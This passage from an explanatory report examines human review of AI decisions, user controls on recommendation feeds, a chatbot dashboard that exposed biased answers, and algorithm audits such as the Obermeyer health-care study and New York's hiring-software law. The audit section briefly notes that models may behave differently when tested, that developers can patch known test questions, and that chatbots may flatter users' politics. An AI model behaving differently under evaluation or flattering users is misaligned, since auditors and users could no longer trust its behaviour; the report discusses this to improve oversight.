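where a is the share of the system's answers that are right, k is the share of those that the reviewer keeps, and c is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. For the LSAT group, this gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725. If the system were right 95% of the time and people kept and corrected answers at the same rates, the result would be 0.871, which is worse than accepting everything. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if the system is right less than about 81% of the time. People might overrule a better system less often, but then they would probably miss more of its mistakes too.

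### Why a wrong answer can pass review

People often treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Kim and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that people may judge an explanation by how fluent or expert it sounds instead of working through it. This fits the link between transparency and trust in the car experiment.

Checking a recommendation also takes effort. If a loan officer has five minutes for each file but needs twenty to check one properly, it is sensible to read the explanation and approve the recommendation, especially if most recommendations are right. A better-written explanation would not give the officer enough time to check.

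The hardest problem is that an explanation of a wrong answer can look just like an explanation of a right one. For the applicant whose debt a credit agency reported as 15 instead of 5, a feature attribution could correctly show the officer that debt had lowered the score. It would look the same for an applicant who really owed 15, so the officer could not use it to find the mistake.

### When the reviewer can check the answer

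*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer. In the paper's example, if a system reports only that a maze has an exit, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. A path that crosses a wall proves that the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit.

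Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In eight of them, people who saw explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. In three of these, people did as well when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence. In the other five, the explanation let people check the answer. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. They also classified explanations of logic questions as not allowing it. The later LSAT result suggests that whether people can check an answer depends on the quality of the explanation as well as on the task.

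A loan officer can check the explanation "the payslip shows 2,400 a month but the bank statement shows 1,600" by opening both documents, but can't check "income lowered the score by 0.8" that way. Nobody can check in advance whether an applicant will repay, so explanations are likely to help more with facts about an application than with the prediction.

The officer also needs access to those documents and enough time to read them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind the verdict, and found them the most useful source whether the system was right or wrong. They consulted the documents less when they also had a written explanation. In early test sessions without a time limit, people had often read the documents so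 closely that they ignored the system. The researchers then limited participants to five minutes per claim, partly to make the task more realistic.

It also helps if reviewers form their own view first. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research on more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because people and AI made different mistakes. A doctor who simply adopts the AI's diagnosis adds no separate judgement. Matschak and colleagues recommend recording reviewers' judgement before showing them any explanation and asking them to justify any change of mind, although their experiment tested neither measure.

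Explanations and time to check them don't help if the reviewer isn't free to disagree with the system. At UnitedHealth, even an employee with a perfect explanation and plenty of time to check it would have had to miss the managers' target to give a patient much more time than nH Predict estimated.

### Who chooses the system

Reviewers rarely choose the system they have to check, but participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment on accuracy and transparency chose among three systems. One was 75% accurate and fully transparent, another was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95% accurate but not transparent at all. Some participants read that they alone were responsible for the choice and had to be able to justify it.

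In the main analysis, the odds of preferring accuracy to transparency were 1.45 times as high in the accountable group, the opposite of what we would expect if being answerable made deployers consider the people who must check the system. After excluding participants who had misremembered whether they were accountable, the researchers found that the effect was no longer significant and decided not to interpret it. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to expect that having to justify a purchase will lead a lender to buy a system its officers can check.

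Participants also did not have to justify individual decisions later or work with the system they chose. A manager who had to defend particular refusals to a regulator might choose differently. The way a seller describes a system's accuracy could affect how much a deployer trusts it. Participants rated their chosen system as more competent when they read that it was accurate in, for example, 95 cases out of 100 than when they read that it was wrong in 5.

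### Blame for an error nobody could see

A loan officer who approves a wrong refusal is easy to blame because they signed it, even if they are a moral crumple zone, taking blame that belongs to the lender and the developer. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the officer could have noticed. Even the most successful group in the LSAT experiment left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected, although its members had the full question, a clear explanation and a task they could work through themselves. It would be unreasonable to expect more from an officer who sees only a score and a list of factors.

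A record of the officer's first judgement would help a regulator decide whom to question. If the officer had rated a letter highly and then accepted the model's low rating, the regulator could ask the officer why. If the officer had no information on which to base a judgement, the approval added nothing, and the regulator should question whoever designed the review.

The lender can also find out in advance how well its review works by putting files with known errors into the officers' normal workload and counting how many they catch. If they catch four in ten, the lender can expect about six in ten similar errors to reach applicants. It can then give the officers more time or better information, or stop using the system for those decisions. If it does none of these things, it can't reasonably blame an officer for signing a file with one of those errors.

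## What lets users steer a system they cannot inspect?

A loan officer who doubts a score can refuse to sign. People who scroll through a video feed or talk to a chatbot don't approve each output in advance, but companies give them buttons, sliders and settings to influence what comes next. People can use these controls without understanding the model, and understanding it doesn't necessarily let them change what it does. They can also feel in control when they have no effect on the output.

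### Controls that satisfy people

*The Illusion of Control* (2018) tested a slider that was supposed to adjust a Twitter feed by popularity. For some users it worked, and for others it put the posts in random order. Users were more satisfied when they had a slider, whether it worked or not. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often held themselves responsible, so a fake control could shift blame from a company to its customers.

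The effect on satisfaction may be small, though. The random slider had raised it by about one point on a seven-point scale in 2018. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 762 American adults browsed a feed for a minute with a working slider, a random slider, no slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The groups' satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 points on the same scale.

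Only about three in ten people with a slider used it. Using the random slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to people expecting the slider to work, because neither the swap button nor an unused slider made people noticeably more satisfied. They suggest the 2018 result was larger because that feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider gave people something new to read.

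But the working slider did not satisfy people much more than the random one did. So a platform or regulator can't tell whether a control works by asking users if they are happy with it. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) found that small changes to the design of TikTok's feed could strengthen people's sense of agency. Participants liked a version divided into pages best. Pages may make it easier to stop scrolling, but they don't change which videos TikTok recommends.

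Even a control that works can be too weak to matter. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants earned more for accurate predictions and could choose to rely on a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose the model was 32% when they could not change its predictions and 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

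A second experiment varied how much participants could adjust the model. When they could not change it, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. A limit of 2 percentiles is small compared with an average error of 17.5, but almost as many participants chose the model with that limit as with a limit of 10.

This helped the participants, who made smaller errors because more of them used the model. But a company could use the same method to get people to accept a bad system. A lender that lets its officers change every score by a trivial amount might get their cooperation while leaving them unable to reverse most refusals.

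### Correcting the reason for a decision

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into two folders and shows users which words it relied on. Users can then change how it sorts by adding words, removing them or adjusting how much each one counts.

To choose a folder, the program starts with each folder's share of the messages already sorted. It multiplies this by the probability of finding each of the new message's words in that folder, and picks the folder with the higher result. It estimates a word's probability as

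(F + p) ÷ (the sum of F + p over every different word found in either folder)

Here F is the number of times a word appears in the messages of the folder whose probability the program is estimating. p is normally 1, and it keeps a word that has never appeared in that folder from having a probability of zero.

Suppose the sum is 200 for each folder, and "Stanley" (as in the Stanley Cup) appears three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is 4/200 = 0.02 for hockey and 1/200 = 0.005 for baseball, so each "Stanley" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by four. A user who thinks the word should count for more can drag its bar up, which raises p and has the same effect as if the word had appeared more often. If p rises to 5, the hockey probability becomes 8/204, or about 0.039, and each "Stanley" multiplies the odds by almost eight.

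As users sort more messages, F grows, and a fixed p would have less effect. The program therefore recalculates p to keep the correction at the same relative strength. Arrows show how each change affects the program's confidence, a grey background marks messages that have just switched folders, and users can undo as many changes as they like.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to teach the program to separate hockey messages from baseball messages, starting with only ten sorted messages. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only put messages in the right folder. The table gives averages for each group. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, and is lower when a folder contains messages that don't belong in it or lacks messages that do.

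| | Explanations and word controls | Sorting messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted by the participant | 47 | 182 |
| F1 at the end of the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 after retraining on every word in the sorted messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with the full program got better results from far fewer messages and scored 52% higher on a test of how the program made its predictions. The last row comes from a later analysis that left out the participants' corrections to individual words. In that analysis, the group that had sorted more messages did better, so plain examples can beat explanations when people have plenty of examples and time to label them.

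The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the explanations, because the comparison group had neither the explanations nor the word controls. EluciDebug also used a simple model that began with only ten words, and a large neural network has no comparable word list for a user to edit.

### When people ask why, and what platforms answer

People do not always want an explanation. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment with 227 single people on a fictional dating site. The site said it normally produced five "Top Picks" for each user, then gave people two, five or ten. Those who got five trusted the site without an explanation. Those who got ten trusted it more after a short explanation, while those who got two needed a detailed one.

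The result suggests that companies should explain outcomes that are likely to surprise people, and give more detail when an outcome disappoints them. But the researchers had invented the site's matching system, and they measured trust, which an explanation can increase without helping anyone get better matches.

Social media companies offer explanations through links such as "Why am I seeing this?". In *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) had 120 people evaluate examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants were generally satisfied with the explanations, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclosed how their algorithms worked. People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more highly, and ratings depended more on this knowledge than on the platform or style of explanation.

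Their doubts were reasonable, at least about TikTok. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared TikTok's explanations with the recorded behaviour of automated accounts. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. Other reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, were too general to help anyone change their feed.

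A false explanation can also lead people to use the wrong control. A user who believed TikTok's explanation might try to get rid of unwanted videos by not commenting, and would have no way of knowing why this failed.

### What the buttons do

In 2022, the non-profit Mozilla tested YouTube's user controls. Its report *Does This Button Work?* states that 22,722 volunteers shared data on their recommendations through a browser extension. Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed* explains that the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In a comparison group, the button did nothing.

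YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" control prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" prevented 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. In Mozilla's survey of 2,757 participants, 39.3% felt the controls had no effect on their recommendations.

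In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a very different result for "Not interested". Their automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right, and then tried one method of removing that topic from their recommendations. On average, "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, although watching the 40 videos had not changed those much either.

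The two tests measured different things. Liu and colleagues used accounts that repeatedly rejected the topic and did nothing else that might confuse the signal. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they chose to and kept using YouTube, so some may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected. The button seems to work for someone who uses it as persistently as an automated account, but much less well for ordinary users. Many people don't use it at all, since 44% of the 300 American adults Liu and colleagues surveyed did not know it existed. Both tests date from 2022, so their results may not apply to YouTube's current system.

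A more recent test of TikTok separates the effect of a button from the effect of a person's history. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, recorded which videos an automated account had watched and sent TikTok the same record from new accounts. This gave them several accounts with identical histories that they could treat differently. In one experiment, they began with an account that had shown a strong interest in cooking and measured what share of its next 200 videos were about cooking.

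| What the copied accounts did with cooking videos | Share of the feed about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from the share in a feed without personalisation. Skipping also helped, which suggests that the users in *The Illusion of Control* who scrolled quickly past unwanted posts had found a useful method. The button works better, but TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

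Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the comparison with cooking, fitness and sports betting, five times each. After rejecting the topic for 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching it. In 11 of 15 runs after skipping and 5 of 15 after pressing "Not Interested", TikTok soon showed these accounts significantly more of the topic than it showed accounts that kept rejecting it.

Whether this is a fault depends on the user. Someone who has started to enjoy cooking again would want the feed to bring back cooking videos, but someone trying to stop gambling might watch one betting video in a weak moment and still want TikTok to follow their earlier request. TikTok can't tell these users apart by what they watch, so it would have to let them say whether a rejection is permanent.

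Pressing "Not Interested" also helps only after an unwanted video has appeared. In 2025, TikTok introduced sliders for broad topics, and Instagram began letting people edit a list of the interests it had inferred from their activity. These tools let users state preferences in advance. Kaplan and colleagues did not test them, but researchers could use their method to do so by copying an account, moving one slider on one copy and comparing the two feeds.

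The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how auditors checked these options. YouTube's auditors looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an effect. For Facebook and Instagram, whose audit reports were almost identical, the auditors confirmed that users could easily find and change the option. *Beyond the Checkbox* criticises the audits for overlooking how people experience the controls.

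A before-and-after comparison is better than confirming that a menu exists, but it could miss a placebo, because the random slider also changed people's feeds. An auditor also has to check that the recommendations changed in the direction the user chose, and by more than they would have changed anyway.

### Changing what a chatbot assumes about its user

Chatbots can adapt their answers to characteristics that users never mentioned. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a tool that estimates the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B. It displays these estimates beside the conversation. If an estimate is wrong, the user can correct it by pressing an arrow, and the chatbot writes a new answer.

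The estimates come from directions in the activations, like those researchers use for features. To change an assumption, the software moves the activation along such a direction:

new activation = old activation + N × v

Here v is the direction and N is the size of the push, which Chen and colleagues set to 8. In the earlier example, the activation (2, 1, 5) had a strength of 2.0 in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Adding 8 times the direction gives (6.8, 7.4, 5), which raises the strength to 10.0. The dashboard uses one set of directions to display the estimates and another to change them, because the second set was better at changing the answers.

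Chen and colleagues tested the method with 30 questions for each characteristic. They generated answers for contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the right user. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93 to 100% of the questions. Some of the changes affected content as well as tone. The chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

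Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six exchanges, its estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants rated their desire to see the estimates at 6.11 out of 7 and their desire to use the controls at 6.00. Some were uncomfortable learning what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy.

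Nearly half the participants used the controls to discover biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants got more detailed answers when they told the system they were male. Another, a woman who found the answers better after she set her gender to male, said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

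In these cases the control also gave users evidence for holding the developer to account. A participant could show a regulator two answers to the same question and ask the developer to justify the difference. But the arrows shift the model's activations by a fixed amount, which may be larger than the shift an ordinary conversation would cause, so an investigator should check whether men and women get different answers without the dashboard. The participants were also few and highly educated, and the model is now old.

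Users could try to correct a chatbot by typing "I am a man". Five participants compared the dashboard with writing instructions and preferred the dashboard because it saved them from typing long prompts. The study didn't test the same corrections made in writing, so it doesn't show which method works better. Written instructions can strongly affect a model's answers. When Nguyen and colleagues told a model to be honest and fair, it gave moral reasons even after training on reversed rules.

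Instructions also work with any chatbot, and the person who wrote them can reread and change them. Only someone with access to a model's activations can build a dashboard like TalkTuner, so the developer usually has to choose to offer one. A dashboard's main advantage is that it can reveal an assumption the user would not have thought to correct. The man who kept getting suggestions for dresses had never mentioned his gender, and could see on the dashboard that the chatbot had assumed he was a woman.

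### What a real control would need

Suppose someone trying to stop betting asks a video platform for less gambling content. They should be able to see the effect, for example as a count of betting videos in their feed before and after the request. Hsu and colleagues point out that many social media settings have effects that are vague, delayed or impossible for users to verify.

The setting should also persist, even if the person watches a betting video late one night. The platform would have to give an explicit choice priority over viewing habits, much as EluciDebug kept a user's corrections at full strength while new messages arrived.

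Users must be able to reverse a lasting choice, or one mistaken press could remove a subject for good. People experiment more freely when they can undo a choice, and they may need to experiment to find out what a setting does. Someone with a gambling problem might still prefer a delay of a day or two before a setting that hides gambling content switches off.

The hardest requirement to meet is a way to check that the setting works. A user has one account and can't see what the feed would have contained without the request. The platform could show both versions side by side, but it would be supplying evidence about its own product. Outside researchers can compare copied accounts independently, although Kaplan and colleagues had to reverse-engineer parts of TikTok's app to do so.

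Some settings have no visible effect even when they work, so users depend entirely on outside checks. Hsu and colleagues recount that Facebook once let people restrict their data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with third-party apps that those friends used. Users could not have discovered this from their own screens. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

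## What can an audit show that an explanation cannot?

Researchers audit a system when they test whether one of its settings works. An explanation usually covers one output or one model, while an auditor can look for patterns across thousands of people.

Suppose a lender receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and gives a truthful explanation to everyone it refuses. It tells one applicant that her income was too low and another that his debt was too high. No applicant can tell from their own letter that the lender approved 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Someone can discover this only by collecting the decisions and knowing whether each applicant is a man or a woman. But a woman who learns about the gap still doesn't know whether her own refusal was a mistake, or what she could do to reverse it.

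### Checking a lender's approval rates

An auditor should choose a standard before looking at any results, because otherwise the lender could pick one it already meets. American employers often use the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate deserves investigation if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a rule of thumb rather than a law. Suppose our auditor applies it to loans.

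The auditor then needs a sample. If the lender picks the files, it can leave out its worst branch, so the auditor should ask for every decision from a fixed period or draw files at random. If the lender has not recorded applicants' sex or race, the auditor has to ask the applicants or estimate them from other data, and both methods introduce errors.

The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67, which is below 0.8. Another measure might give a different result. Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three measures and Dutch applicants worse on another.

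Even a lender that treats both groups alike will approve slightly different shares of them by chance. The standard error estimates the typical size of such chance differences:

standard error = √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group.

| | 50 people per group | 1,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
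| Men approved | 15 | 300 |
| Women approved | 10 | 200 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Standard error of the difference | 8.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Difference divided by standard error | 1.2 | 5.2 |

The gap in the smaller audit is weak evidence because it falls short of the roughly two standard errors that researchers commonly want before they rule out chance. If the lender's true approval rate were 25% for both groups, a gap of 10 points or more would appear about 30% of the time. Two more approvals for women would have raised the ratio to 0.8. In the larger audit, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million.

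With a very large sample, an auditor can also be almost certain that a small gap exists. With 10,000 people in each group and approval rates of 30% and 28%, the difference is about 3.1 standard errors, but the ratio is 0.93, so the lender passes. The auditor should therefore report the size of the gap and its uncertainty, along with the period covered, the model version and any missing data.

The audit report won't show why the gap exists or whether it is acceptable. The women may have had lower incomes, for example. To test this, the auditor can recalculate every score without income and see how much the gap shrinks, and a regulator can ask the lender to justify the weight it gives to income. An explanation of the formula is useful at this stage, but without the audit nobody would have known there was a gap to explain.

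### A health-care program that predicted the wrong thing

Auditors can also discover that a system is good at the wrong task. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

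The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra care, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital with their medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

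The fault was using cost as a stand-in for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less because they had less access to it. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill they were. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

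Feature attributions alone would not have exposed this. If two patients had the same four conditions, but one received $8,000 of care last year and the other $6,200, SHAP could correctly show that lower past spending reduced the second patient's score. But SHAP divides the predicted cost among the model's inputs, so it cannot show that cost was the wrong thing to predict. It would have attributed nothing to race, which was not an input. A doctor who noticed how much past spending counted might have suspected a problem, but would have needed many other patients' records to confirm it.

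An auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would also have missed the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by checking the scores against something the software was not designed to predict.

Doctors' reviews corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score level, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level.

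When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs but trained the software to predict a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. So the audit led to a way to change what the system did, although the manufacturer cooperated by choice.

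Choosing a better target may not always need a study of this size. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method, tests it on the same problem with the records of only 1,024 patients, and reports that the method can identify the least biased target from small samples.

### What auditors need to see

Obermeyer and colleagues had data on the software's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health, and they knew what the manufacturer had trained the software to predict. Few outsiders get this much information. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access.

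| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The system's answers to queries | Run test questions and try to provoke failures |
| Grey box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Search for failures more efficiently |
| White box | Weights, activations and the ability to train the model further | Study the mechanism and look for hidden abilities |
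| Outside the box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results and help from staff | Trace a fault to a decision that somebody made |

An auditor can learn a good deal about a model from queries alone. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) suggest testing medical advice with two patient profiles that differ only in a name, one common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other among those of African descent. An auditor could run the same test on a model. Kusner and Loftus warn that these tests can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

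*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least to be able to query a system, because the responses give them concrete evidence about that particular system, whatever is inside it. Auditors can also repeat a query thousands of times, which they could not do with a loan officer. The paper calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, but models may behave differently when auditors test them.

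Casper and colleagues add that an auditor who only queries a model can find failures but cannot rule them out, since nobody can try every input. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers and leave the underlying fault in place. If a filter blocks harmful answers before they reach the auditor, the auditor cannot tell whether the model itself is safe.

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use that to search for failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see what it might do if someone stole or adapted it, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a language model's safety training. In the exercise with the hidden goal, the one team that failed could only talk to the model.

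Some claims for internal access are less convincing. Casper and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know if a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. They think that if a program could not tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against flattery than any set of sample answers. But a different program might find that information, and finding it would not prove flattery, because the activations can contain a user's politics without affecting the model's answers.

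Documents and staff often matter more for accountability than queries to the system. An auditor could have learned what to check from a single page stating that the health-care software predicted cost, while thousands of queries might have returned only risk scores. Casper and colleagues note that internal test reports also show how a developer responded to a problem it had found, which a regulator needs to know to decide whether anyone was at fault.

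Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated and suggest ways to protect secrets. Auditors could run their tests on the company's servers without copying the model, or use secure rooms at its offices, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Confidentiality agreements, which financial auditors already sign, would make them liable for leaks. Remote testing needs care, because an auditor could reconstruct a model's weights from some kinds of results. Someone would have to settle disputes over which requests are safe.

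### Inside and outside auditors

According to Casper and colleagues, Raji and colleagues identified five general limitations of algorithm audits: scope, auditor independence, access, professional standards, and publication of methods and results. Internal and external auditors tend to have different weaknesses.

A company's own auditors can question engineers and read documents before a product launches, when faults are easier to correct. But their employer decides what they examine, what the public learns and whether they keep their jobs. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the tech industry's power, notes that Twitter dissolved its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk took over, and that Microsoft laid off its entire AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

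Journalists and academics have no contract with the company they audit, so they can publish findings it dislikes. But they usually have limited access, and the company can revoke it. In August 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were investigating political advertising and misinformation on Facebook.

Consultants hired to audit a company may get access to its files without being its employees. But they know the company can choose a more lenient consultancy the following year. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveys this growing field and raises the possibility of accrediting auditors. Accreditation might keep out incompetent auditors, but the companies they audit would still pay them.

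### New York's law on hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools every year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and race. Employers must publish the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

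A few months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers. Wright and colleagues report that the students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Most of the other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An investigator who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

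Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be fairer than critics fear, but employers with bad results may also have kept them private. The law does not forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that withheld its audit would risk fines of up to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more.

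Most employers lease their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the seller's training data or how the system works. The city regulates local employers but has no authority over software companies based elsewhere.

Candidates gain little control over the outcome. An employer must tell them how to request another selection process, but doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. If the employer doesn't offer one, a candidate who distrusts the tool can only apply elsewhere. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, objects to news stories that said the law makes employers prove their software isn't sexist or racist, because the audits don't fully test for discrimination.

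*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office examines how public bodies perform, published a review calling the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city relied on complaints, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls about hiring tools to its public hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

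Two groups of officials got those results from the same public documents, so neither secrecy nor complex software can explain the difference. The agency could have used the workbook it had for such checks or consulted the city's technology office, but it did neither.

Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that hotline staff told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The agency accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, to look for violations that nobody had reported, or to fully investigate those the comptroller had identified.

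In its defence, the agency cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread violations. But it would probably lack such evidence even if violations were widespread, since candidates rarely know whether an employer should have published an audit and most test complaints were misdirected. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the agency no power to investigate without a complaint, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it.

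### Voluntary audits of advanced AI models

Casper and colleagues report that, as of January 2024, developers of advanced AI models did most of the testing themselves and decided which results to publish. Some voluntarily gave external auditors access to their newest models, but as far as the public knew, those auditors could do little more than send queries and read summary documents. Unless a law requires more, developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see.

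Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether auditors who reported no problems only asked the system test questions or also examined its weights and internal documents.

### Do audits help the companies they examine?

AI Now argues that audits "run the risk of entrenching power within the tech industry". Companies can treat an audit as a routine cost and carry on with the same business. They also develop and license auditing tools. Where the law sets no clear standard, they or the auditors they hire can choose to look for the least threatening harms. Policymakers who rely on audits may neglect firm limits on what companies are allowed to do, and may leave researchers and affected communities to find the harm with far less money than the companies have.

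AI Now also cites an argument by Gansky and McDonald that a focus on fairness and accountability can keep people from asking whether a system would be just even if it did its task perfectly. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised this kind of question when it objected that scoring every welfare applicant was disproportionate, and equalizing error rates would not have resolved that objection. Employers can comply with New York's law by publishing a low ratio and changing nothing, which supports another part of the criticism.

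The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, written before AI Now's criticism, was more hopeful, welcoming the growth of auditing as a flexible way to increase accountability while allowing innovation. AI Now itself says that audits by journalists and independent researchers have been pivotal in building public pressure over AI's harms.

The health-care audit is good evidence that audits can do more than adjust technical details. Obermeyer and colleagues questioned what the software was for, and its manufacturer was willing to change the target. A better target would direct more help to Black patients who were already ill, but it would not remove the barriers that had kept them from getting care.

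AI Now has more confidence in regulators' inspections than in broad audits. It cites, for example, the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms. In such cases, regulators examined whether a company had violated a clearly stated standard, and typically considered the technical findings alongside other evidence, including executives' testimony.

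## What makes organisations answer for what is found?

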